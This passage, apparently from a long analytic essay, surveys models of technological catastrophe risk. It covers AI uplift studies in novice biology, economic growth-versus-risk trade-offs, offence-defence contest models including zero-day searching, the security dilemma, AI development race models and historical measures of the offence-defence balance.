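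Assuming constant rates is another weak point, because the risk depends heavily on whether safety improves faster than the capability spreads. Sotos shows that if *E* grows at a yearly rate *r*, a median of *y* years shrinks to ln(1 + *ry*)/*r*. With growth of 2 per cent, the 39 years in the example become 29, and the 3,900 years become about 220. If *E* instead stayed at 180,000 while better practice cut the accident probability by 2 per cent a year, all future risk would add up to 50 years' worth at the starting rate. Civilisation would have about a 41 per cent chance of never having the disaster if the probability started at one in ten million, and about a 99 per cent chance if it started at one in a billion.

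Sotos argues that letting *P* vary around an average can only shorten survival, which would make his figures a best case. This is true if *P* varies from person to person, since one person who is certain to act is enough to cause a catastrophe, but not if everybody shares the same *P* and the analyst doesn't know what it is. Suppose *P*, here the accident rate, is equally likely to be one in ten million or one in a billion. Putting the average of the two into the formula gives a chance of about one in 9,000 of surviving 1,000 years. Calculating the chance of survival at each rate and then averaging gives 42 per cent, nearly all of it from the lower rate.

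Assuming independence can also make the formula overestimate risk. Accidents with a shared cause, such as a faulty part sold to many laboratories, tend to cluster, and for a given average number of accidents, clustering usually leaves more years with none.

Sotos accounts for defence within *E*, because a good defence reduces the number of people whose attack or accident could succeed. He doubts that defence could hold *E* at zero for long. Each remedy might work against only one threat. If a million threats were possible and each took a year to counter, *E* could stay above zero for a million years. A remedy also has to reach people in time, perhaps in billions of doses.

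### Whether AI enlarges the number of capable people

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, might increase *E* by giving beginners help that once required an expert. They do well in written tests. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

People using the models also do well on biology problems solved at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave such problems to 57 biology novices. Some novices used language models, and others had only the internet. Those with the models were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better still, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

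Laboratory work is a harder test of whether language models help novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run from June to August 2025, of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of the time, with the safety filters off. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent).

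That result does not show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

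One explanation is that laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back through the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another, which is that many of the failures followed bad advice from the models. On one task, the original analysis suggested that 56 of the people with language models had planned the work correctly but only 12 had carried it out, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a workable plan, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41 per cent. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect in a new trial, but only a trial could confirm it.

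The results surprised forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 77 people beforehand for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median guess was that 27 per cent of those with language models would succeed. Virologists were furthest off, at 40 per cent. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found success rates of 25 per cent with the models and 5 per cent without, the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, accidents included, would roughly double. Under Sotos's formula, five times as many capable people would mean five times the yearly risk. The forecasters evidently thought other things hold people back, such as getting the materials, which Hong and colleagues supplied.

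Hong and colleagues tested whether novices succeeded, but didn't test whether the models made them safer, which also matters for harm without misuse. If AI draws poorly trained people into difficult biology, *E* and the accident rate could both rise, but if it gives good safety advice, the accident rate could fall.

### What faster growth does to total risk

Sotos has to assume values for *E* and *P*. Economists have instead built models in which risk changes as a society gets richer and better equipped, and used them to ask whether it would be safer for this development to happen quickly or slowly.

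Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, accept that faster technological development may raise the yearly risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably final) in the short run. They still think it typically lowers the chance that such a catastrophe ever happens, partly because a faster society spends less time at each level of technology. In a simplified version of this argument, the yearly risk at technology level *A* is *h*(*A*), and technology advances at speed *s*. Total exposure is the sum of *h*(*A*)/*s* over all the levels society passes through, and the chance of survival is e^(−exposure). A dangerous stage that lasts 50 years at 1 per cent a year leaves a 61 per cent chance of survival. If society gets through it twice as fast, the chance is 78 per cent.

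This argument needs the danger to end, because a yearly risk that never falls makes catastrophe almost certain eventually, however fast society develops.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell's other reason is that richer people will give up more consumption for safety, because an extra unit of consumption is worth less to them and they have a better future to lose. In another version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call the result an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which risk rises with development and then falls.

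Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, lists signs that rich countries have begun to shift in this direction. For example, health takes up a growing share of research spending, and the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. He describes this evidence as correlational. It also supports this argument less than it appears to, because people buy health care largely for themselves, whereas protection against a global catastrophe benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's safety argument relies on somebody choosing policy well for society as a whole, and nobody has that role in Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition.

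Inventing something can be dangerous, and so can living with it afterwards. Economists call the first danger transition risk (for example, a particle-physics experiment that might destroy the Earth) and the second state risk (for example, a standing nuclear arsenal). According to a passage about the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), running the same experiments sooner leaves the total transition risk unchanged, unless risk rises more than proportionately with the pace of experiment, in which case going faster increases the total. In a simple example, total exposure is *S*/*g* + *Kg*, where *g* is the growth rate and *S* and *K* measure state and transition risk. The safest growth rate is then √(*S*/*K*), which is above zero if there is any state risk.

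According to the abstract of the December 2025 version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the safest rate of technological growth is "typically positive" and possibly high. Below that rate, faster growth would make people both richer and safer, so society would have no reason to slow it.

The economist Charles Jones asks a different question in *The A.I. Dilemma*, namely how much existential risk is worth accepting in return for growth. The basic trade-off is easy to derive. Suppose a technology raises consumption by a fraction *g* each year and brings a yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone, and that people can stop using it whenever they like and keep what they have gained. They should go on for as long as

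*g* > *δ* × *v*

where *v* is the value people place on being alive, measured against their consumption. It rises as they get richer, so at some point they should stop.

How soon people should stop depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption fades. Suppose *g* is 8 per cent, *δ* is 1 per cent and *v* starts at 5, so people should stop when *v* reaches 8. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, they should continue for about 37 years and accept a 31 per cent chance of extinction. If the benefit fades faster (in economists' terms, a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 rather than 1), they should stop after about five years, having accepted a risk of about 5 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that two people who agree about the danger could still disagree about whether to accept it.

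Clancy makes a similar comparison for science as a whole. He estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody who earns $50,000 a year. He weighs this benefit against the dangers of a "time of perils", which begins when advances in biology make engineered pandemics more likely. If civilisation itself is not at risk, he calculates that the benefits of science outweigh the harms as long as the new dangers add less than about 0.15 percentage points to yearly mortality, or about 12 million deaths a year at today's population. He thinks the best forecasts are well below that threshold. Clancy is mainly worried about bioterrorism, but the threshold would be the same if all the deaths were accidental.

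Including risks to civilisation itself can reverse the case for speeding up science. The specialists whose forecasts Clancy uses put the yearly risk of extinction at about 140 times the figure from superforecasters, people with a strong record of short-term prediction. If the specialists are right and the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare, speeding up science does more harm than good in one version of his model. On the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more than that for the model to give the same result. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' figures.

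These models differ mainly in what they assume would happen if progress stopped. In the simple version of Jones's trade-off, stopping is perfectly safe, so all the risk comes from growth. Aschenbrenner and Trammell object to that assumption because, if dangerous technology already exists, a society that stops advancing still faces the risk every year without getting any nearer to a remedy. In Clancy's account, the worst biological dangers have yet to arrive, so speeding up science would bring them sooner. The case for faster progress is therefore stronger the more of the danger comes from existing technology, such as nuclear arsenals, rather than from technology not yet invented.

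### The order in which technologies arrive

So far the question has been whether to speed everything up or slow everything down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner study "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. Differential technological development, which Bostrom supports, instead means changing the order in which technologies are developed, by delaying dangerous ones and bringing forward those that protect against them.

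Sotos's formula can show what this might achieve. In the earlier example of 180,000 people with an accident rate of one in ten million, if a complete defence arrived ten years after the dangerous technology, the chance of disaster in that gap would be about 16 per cent. Doubling the speed of all research would cut the gap to five years and the chance to 9 per cent. Bringing only the defence forward by eight years would cut the chance to less than 4 per cent, and if the defence came first, there would be no gap.

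But speeding up the wrong part can make things worse. Clancy imagines a philanthropist who makes academic science more productive and so brings forward the ability to engineer bioweapons. The defence comes from advances in AI, which happen largely outside universities, so the philanthropist's grants don't speed it up. If the weapons arrive five years sooner and the defence does not, the gap between them grows from ten years to fifteen, and the chance of disaster in the example rises to about 24 per cent.

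The mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could control the order for long. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, which Clancy quotes, he argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone "to separate the lions from the lambs". He thought that attempts to keep military science secret worked for perhaps five years at most. Clancy replies that several years could be very valuable if transformative AI is close. The example supports him if a defence will eventually arrive, because delaying the dangerous technology by five years would halve a ten-year gap. If no defence ever came, the delay would only postpone the danger.

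Von Neumann's objection is hardest to answer when the same technology is both useful and dangerous. Sotos describes a future in which hospitals treat cancer with viruses that staff program for each patient, and perhaps a million people engineer viruses every working day. Delaying the danger would also delay the treatment. If one of these viruses became highly contagious, a vaccine could protect everyone else, but even if it were ready in time, people might refuse it because it would rule out the treatment if they later developed cancer.

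## Models of attack and defence, and their bearing on actors who mean no harm

In Sotos's formula, defence only reduces the number of people whose attack or accident could succeed. To work out how much defence a society needs, and whether it can keep up with attackers who are also investing, we need a model in which both sides invest. Such models describe deliberate attack, but they also matter for governments that don't want to attack anyone. A government that might not survive an attack has reason to fear one, and fear leads governments to arm, cut corners and sometimes strike first.

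### Two ways to measure the balance

A contest success function is a formula that gives the attacker's expected success from what each side invests. Garfinkel and Dafoe write it as

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

where *A* is the attacker's investment, *D* is the defender's and *S* is the attacker's success. Success might be the area of land captured, or just whether the attack worked. Investment might be money, military strength or the well-being that people give up. Money is the easiest to count, but lost well-being is often more relevant to what governments decide.

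Political scientists used to treat the balance as a fixed ratio. Sean Lynn-Jones, for example, puts it at 3:1 if a state must spend $3 million to defeat one that spends $1 million. A fixed ratio implies that $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million, which need not be true. A defender that can afford to wall off only half its border gains little, because the attacker can go round the end of the wall. With twice the money, the defender can wall off the whole border, and the attacker may then need far more than twice as much to get through.

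France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian frontier, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources.

They therefore propose two measures that can change with the scale of the conflict:

- **Ratio-for-success** is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success. In Lynn-Jones's example it is one third. A higher figure means that attack is easier.
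- **Success-from-a-ratio** is how well the attacker can expect to do at a given ratio of investments, for example when both sides spend the same.

The balance can shift on either measure because both sides invest more, even without a new kind of weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe look in particular for offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which growing investment first helps the attacker and later the defender.

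### Searching for software flaws

Their clearest example is the search for zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's Natanz nuclear facility, used four in Microsoft Windows. Attackers look for flaws to exploit and defenders look for flaws to repair, so a better search tool could help either side.

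Suppose a piece of software has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The two sides search independently, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. The attacker finds min(*N*, *A*) flaws, meaning whichever of the two numbers is smaller. The share of all flaws that the defender has missed is (*N* − min(*N*, *D*))/*N*. The attacker can therefore expect this many zero-days:

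*S* = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*))/*N*

If a piece of software has ten flaws and the attacker and defender put equal effort into finding them, an effort of 2 lets each side find two. The defender has then missed 80 per cent of the flaws, so the attacker gets 1.6 zero-days (flaws the defender hasn't found) on average. That average rises to 2.5 at an effort of 5, then falls to 1.6 at 8 and zero at 10.

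At first, the two sides mostly find different flaws by chance, so more searching helps the attacker find more flaws that the defender has missed. Later, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so the attacker mostly finds ones the defender already knows about. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the first stage gap exploitation and the second defensive saturation.

The ratio-for-success follows the same pattern. To expect to find one zero-day, the attacker needs an effort of 1.25 when the defender's effort is 2, an effort of 2 when it is 5, and an effort of 5 when it is 8. Once the defender's effort passes 9, the attacker can't expect to find one, however much they search.

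The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by looking for flaws, because they rarely find the same ones as attackers. In the model, this holds when flaws are plentiful and effort is low. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, the attacker can expect to keep 9.9 of its ten. It does not hold when the defender can find most of the flaws.

The assumption that the two sides search independently favours the attacker. If both used similar automated tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, and if the overlap were complete, an attacker who made the same effort as the defender would find nothing the defender had missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-run effect of automated searching ambiguous. In the long run they expect it to favour defenders, if the tools become good enough to find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers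 introduce new ones.

### Finding flaws without fixing them

The formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but somebody still has to write a repair and users have to install it. A simple variation, which is not Garfinkel and Dafoe's, allows for this. Suppose that defenders repair only a share *q* of the flaws they find. The attacker can then expect

*S* = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − *q* × min(*N*, *D*))/*N*

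flaws that it can use. Some of these are no longer zero-days, strictly speaking, because the defender knows about them too. With ten flaws and equal effort, the results are as follows.

| Effort on each side | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | If they repair 80 per cent | If they repair half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
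| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

If defenders repair half of the flaws they find, the attacker keeps gaining as effort rises and ends with five usable flaws, so the defender's late advantage disappears. At 80 per cent, the advantage is weaker but remains. Once both sides have found everything, the attacker is left with (1 − *q*) × *N* flaws, a number the defender can reduce by repairing a larger share of them but not by searching further. At an effort of 10, raising *q* from 50 to 90 per cent would cut the attacker's usable flaws from five to one.

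People who mean no harm could make attacks easier by building better tools for finding flaws. A firm might build such a tool to protect its customers, and attackers might get the same tool or something like it. If repairs don't keep pace, the number of usable flaws goes up, even though the tool works as the firm intended.

The variation is crude. Defenders may repair the most dangerous flaws first, so fixing half the flaws would remove more than half of the danger, and automation may speed up repairs as well as searches. Estimating *q* in practice requires data on real patching.

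### Invasions, missiles and drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground warfare. Defenders fight from cover, so attackers need greater numbers where they try to break through, three times as many by an old rule of thumb. But only the attacker knows where the attack will come, so the defender has to spread its forces along the whole front while the attacker concentrates its own.

In their model, the front has a fixed number of points, and neither side can usefully concentrate more than a certain force at any one of them. The attacker loses strength in proportion to the defenders it meets, and whatever is left breaks through. Their main example has ten points, a required advantage of two to one, and a maximum of one unit of force per point. If each side has one unit in total, the attacker sends all of it to a single point, meets a tenth of a unit there, loses 0.2 and gets 0.8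 through. With two units each, 1.2 get through, and with four units each, 0.8. With five units each, nothing gets through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can send at most one unit against it.

The Normandy landings of 1944 depended on gaps in the German defences. The Allies spent a long time deceiving the Germans about where they would land, so the German army had to guard many stretches of coast. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with far larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have defended every plausible landing site more easily, while with far smaller forces, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their aims. In a more detailed model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, larger armies also favour the attacker at first and then the defender.

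The pattern appears whenever four conditions hold together:

- Full protection of any one point stops an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and succeeds to some extent if it gets through anywhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in one another's way. In a standard model, the expected number of hits is *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*), where *A* is the number of missiles, *D* is the number of interceptors, *P* is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target and *Q* is the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. If *P* is 0.8 and *Q* is 0.5, ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit, and a hundred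 against a hundred produce ten. The same share of missiles gets through, but a ship that survives one hit may not survive ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but think a defender might eventually saturate the space around a target with drones, because drones can hover, coordinate and intercept several attackers in turn.

They leave pathogens for later work. If each remedy works against only one threat, as Sotos feared, the second condition would be very hard to meet, because the defender would have to cover an enormous list of possible diseases. Protection against many pathogens would make the condition easier to meet. A vaccine works equally well whether somebody released the pathogen on purpose or by accident, so some defences against attack also make accidents less dangerous.

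### Why states that want peace arm and attack

A contest success function doesn't include the attacker's motive. The same investment brings the same success whether a government wants its neighbour's land or fears that the neighbour is about to invade. The offence-defence balance can therefore be dangerous even if every government would prefer peace.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used Rousseau's story of a stag hunt to illustrate the dilemma. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if everyone stays at his post, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest go hungry. They all prefer stag to rabbit, yet a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will chase a rabbit himself, and if he voices his doubts, he gives the others reason to do the same. The hunters need only reassurance to cooperate, whereas in the better-known prisoner's dilemma each player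 does better by defecting even if the other cooperates.

A state struggles to reassure others when the weapons that protect it can also threaten them. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also seize Germany's colonies and trade. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that it could help the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right, because the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British often overlooked what their own navy could do to Germany.

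Jervis thinks the security dilemma is driven mainly by fear of what happens to a state that holds back while its rival arms. Suppose, for example, that restraint on both sides is worth 4 to each state, arming alone is worth 3, arming together is worth 2 and being the only unarmed state is worth 1. Each state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that the other will. If attack becomes so easy that the only unarmed state would be destroyed, and its payoff falls from 1 to −7, each state needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that the other will hold back, even though neither has become greedier.

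The American argument over the hydrogen bomb was about whether the United States could safely wait. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had a large enough margin of safety to let the Soviet Union take the lead for a while. Supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the weapon first. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show itself because the sea protected it. Austria had strong powers on every side and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so its chancellor, Metternich, claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states. As Jervis puts it, Austria had to threaten or harm others to protect itself.

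Officials can also overlook the peaceful option. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It described what would follow if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, but omitted the case in which neither did, and it recommended that Britain build.

The advantage of striking first, as in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, creates a sharper form of this problem. Suppose a government would lose *a* by striking first and *b* by being struck first, and would lose nothing if both sides kept the peace. If it thinks the chance that the other side is about to attack is *q*, waiting costs it *q* × *b* on average. Striking is the better choice when

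*q* > *a*/*b*

If both sides can retaliate after a surprise attack, a government would lose nearly as much by striking first as by being struck, so it would have to be almost certain of an attack before it struck. If it would lose 10 by striking first and 100 by being struck, a suspicion of just over 10 per cent is enough. Each government knows that the other can make the same calculation, so each side's fear adds to the other's. A single false alarm could make both suspicious enough to strike, although both would choose peace if they trusted each other.

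This threshold can be high even where defence against attack is hopeless. Missile submarines cannot protect cities, but they make striking first more dangerous for the attacker. Jervis therefore sees conditions as favourable to cooperation both when defending is easier than attacking and when neither side can protect itself, so that each deters the other.

### Racing to be first

Governments and companies can also endanger everyone by rushing to build a technology before it is safe, even if they attack no one. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI system in *Racing to the Precipice*, and they say the model also fits other technologies where finishing first gives a large advantage.

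Their model has *n* teams. Each has a level of skill drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity from 0 to 1. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At *e* = 1, it values a rival's success no more than a disaster, but no less either, so no team ever prefers a disaster.

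The case where nobody knows how skilled anyone is, themselves included, shows how the equilibrium works. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Each win that it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. On the other hand, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and it has now made that win riskier, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

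*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

or, if that is more than 1, teams take full precautions.

If each team knows only its own skill, the more skilled teams choose more safety. If everyone's skill is public, the best team always wins, and it takes only as many precautions as its lead over the runner-up allows. Armstrong and colleagues derive a formula for each case, which gives the following chances of disaster when *μ* = 1.

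| Race | Teams know nobody's skill | Each team knows its own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. Ignorance is safest in every row, because with more information weak teams learn that they need to gamble, or a leader learns that a rival is close behind. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for all teams to know each other's skill than for each to know only its own.

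Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. With *μ* = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to about 1 per cent with five. This is because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

The teams would be better off if they all agreed to be careful. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, and it would be 0.5 if both took full precautions. But a team could then raise its own payoff to about 0.54 by cutting its precautions by 18 per cent while its rival kept to the agreement.

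Armstrong and colleagues take the amount of enmity as given, but it plausibly depends on the offence-defence balance. Losing would be much worse if the winner could use the technology to overpower the losers. Losers who could still defend themselves could tolerate a rival's success, so they would have less reason to gamble.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, observe that everyone in this race moves at once, so nobody can watch a rival and respond. In their own model, two firms keep improving a technology until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes only from developing the technology, so it ends once both have stopped. A firm whose rival has stopped prefers to continue as long as the yearly growth rate of its profits would exceed the yearly chance of disaster. Beyond that point, each firm prefers to stop if the other does, so the game is a stag hunt.

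If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, neither goes past that point, because the first to stop knows that the other will then want to stop too. If detection is too slow, both firms may keep racing until disaster, because neither expects its own restraint to stop the other in time. If detection is slow and there is very little trust, meaning that each firm thinks the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make things worse at first, because each firm is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

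These results are compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, because the teams in Armstrong's model learn how skilled their rivals are, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has stopped. An inspection scheme might therefore do best to reveal who has stopped without revealing who is ahead. Even perfect inspection would not make the outcome safe for everyone else, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms weigh the danger only against their own profits, and competing firms develop the technology at least as far as a monopolist would.

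Which of the two stories fits a real race depends on what the competitors want. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that the race to artificial general intelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes a rival more likely to race too, and that the benefits of racing may be smaller than supporters think. Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if their competitors also paused. Taken at face value, their statements fit a stag hunt, but an executive risks little by saying this when nobody expects a pause.

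A laboratory experiment offers some evidence that fear of losing matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate reward but added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The paper attributes unsafe choices to early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, as well as to participants' taste for risk. But participants bore the risk of their own choices, whereas a catastrophe also harms people who were careful.

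### Whether easier attack is always worse

So far, easier attack has meant more danger. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that this is only partly true. In their model, which extends one by the political scientist James Fearon, two equal states decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. An attacker with arms *A* defeats a defender with arms *D* with probability

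*mA*/(*mA* + *D*)

where *m* measures how far the balance favours offence. With equal arms, the attacker wins half the time if *m* is 1 and three-quarters of the time if *m* is 3. The winner takes everything and never needs arms again, while the loser gets nothing.

An example with invented numbers shows the role of fear. Suppose each state has resources of 1 a year and spends 0.1 of them on arms. The issues in dispute are worth 0.4 a year, the rival's territory is worth 0.5, and winning a war costs 0.2 a year from then on. Each state values each year 90 per cent as much as the one before. Attacking a peaceful neighbour is then worthwhile only if the chance of victory is above about 65 per cent. With equal arms, this requires *m* to be above about 1.9.

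If *m* is below 1, neither state attacks. If it is above 1.9, both attack, and greed alone is enough to motivate them. Between those values, neither state gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour, but each would rather attack than wait for an attack it expected. War in this middle range comes only from fear, and Bressler and colleagues identify this case with Jervis's security dilemma.

They then let the states choose how much to arm. As offence gets stronger, each state needs more arms to deter the other, so keeping the peace costs more. Eventually the states can't afford enough arms to deter each other, and they go to war. Once offence has the advantage and war is certain, however, further increases in *m* make the states better off on average. One reason is that extra arms achieve less, so states spend less on them. An attacker who doubles its arms against an equal opponent raises its chance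 of winning from 50 to 67 per cent if *m* is 1, but only from 90 to 95 per cent if *m* is 9. The other reason is that wars end sooner.

A graph of well-being against offensive advantage is therefore roughly U-shaped. States do best when defence is very strong, worst somewhere in the middle, and moderately badly when offence is very strong. Bressler and colleagues cite the Warring States periods of China and Japan, which lasted over a century while conquest was difficult. In China, better organisation and siege technology helped Qin Shi Huang conquer the whole country in nine years, ending the wars between its states.

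In the version of the model where the cost of war is fixed, the result holds only if governments value the present more than the future. Perfectly patient governments would spend everything they had on winning, however strong offence was. The result also fails if even certain victory would leave the winner worse off than peace, because then nobody attacks and stronger offence brings no such benefit. Bressler and colleagues call this the "Pyrrhic victory" condition and suggest that nuclear weapons may meet it when both sides can retaliate. In the example above, the condition holds once winning costs more than about 0.74 a year.

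Most wars that could devastate civilisation would meet that condition, so the U-shape gives little reason for reassurance about them. The main exception is a first strike that leaves the attacker largely unharmed. Such a war would be short and decisive, which counts in its favour in the model. But it could also kill hundreds of millions of people, including many in countries that took no part in it and that a two-state model leaves out.

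Conquest doesn't reliably bring peace either. After Toyotomi Hideyoshi unified Japan in 1590, he had a large and expensive army with nobody left to fight at home, and in 1592 he invaded Korea. At least hundreds of thousands of people died. Bressler and colleagues urge caution because leaders have often started wars that they wrongly expected to win quickly. They also think it is better for states to unite by agreement than by conquest. Their historical cases illustrate the argument, but testing it would take statistical data on many wars.

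### How the balance affects the four types

The offence-defence balance matters most for Type-1 and Type-2a vulnerabilities. It matters much less for Type-0, where there is no attacker, though general preparations such as stockpiling food might limit the damage. It matters little for Type-2b, because no shift in the balance would change what people gain by driving or heating their homes. The balance could still have an indirect effect there, because a government that feared its neighbours would be less willing to weaken its economy by cutting emissions.

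| Type | What changes when attack gets easier |
|---|---|
| Type-0 | Very little |
| Type-1 | More people can cause mass destruction, and each can do more damage |
| Type-2a | Governments need less suspicion to strike first, and losing a race becomes more dangerous |
| Type-2b | Very little, except that frightened governments may cooperate less |

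## What the record of wars shows about offence and defence

If fear of attack pushes peaceful governments into war, as Jervis argued, wars should be more common when attack is easier. This prediction can be tested against centuries of wars, but a fair test needs a measure of the offence-defence balance that doesn't depend on how many wars broke out. Inferring that attack was easy because wars were frequent would assume that the prediction is true.

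### Putting a number on the balance

In their 1998 article *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?*, the political scientists Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed defining the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker would need to seize territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. This is the inverse of Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio-for-success, so a higher figure means that defence is easier.

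Glaser and Kaufmann include several influences on that cost besides technology: geography, the size of the forces, nationalism, and how far a conqueror can use captured resources to conquer more. Nationalism matters because people who fight hard against a foreign occupier make territory more expensive to take. Glaser and Kaufmann leave out alliances, and they assume that both sides use their forces as well as they can, so they treat a general's blunder as a lack of skill and not as a shift in the balance.

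The tank shows why that assumption matters. Tanks are usually thought to have favoured the attacker in the 1930s. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, points out that tanks also dominated the Cold War front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which scholars describe as favouring defence even leaving nuclear weapons aside. If every army had known in 1939 how best to use tanks, the 1930s might count as a time of strong defence too. Germany worked this out before its neighbours did, which Fearon calls a change in the balance of power.

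Jack Levy complained in 1984 that scholars used the term "offence-defence balance" for several different things, including the ease of taking territory, the mobility of weapons and the incentive to strike first. He thought it too vague to be useful in theory. A cost ratio is much clearer, but calculating it for France in 1875, for example, would mean estimating the cost of an invasion that never happened. Historical tests have used cruder measures.

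### Eight periods of European history

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), Van Evera argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy, or when leaders think it is. His main evidence is Europe since the late eighteenth century, which he divides into eight periods. For each period, he asks whether weapons, doctrine, deployments, geography and the social order favoured attack. He also rates diplomacy, mainly by whether defensive alliances worked and whether powers such as Britain would step in against an aggressor. He then asks how easy leaders at the time believed conquest was. The table gives the main ratings.

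| Period | Military factors favoured | All factors together favoured | Leaders thought they favoured | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attackers | Attackers | Attackers | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither | Attackers | Attackers | Medium |
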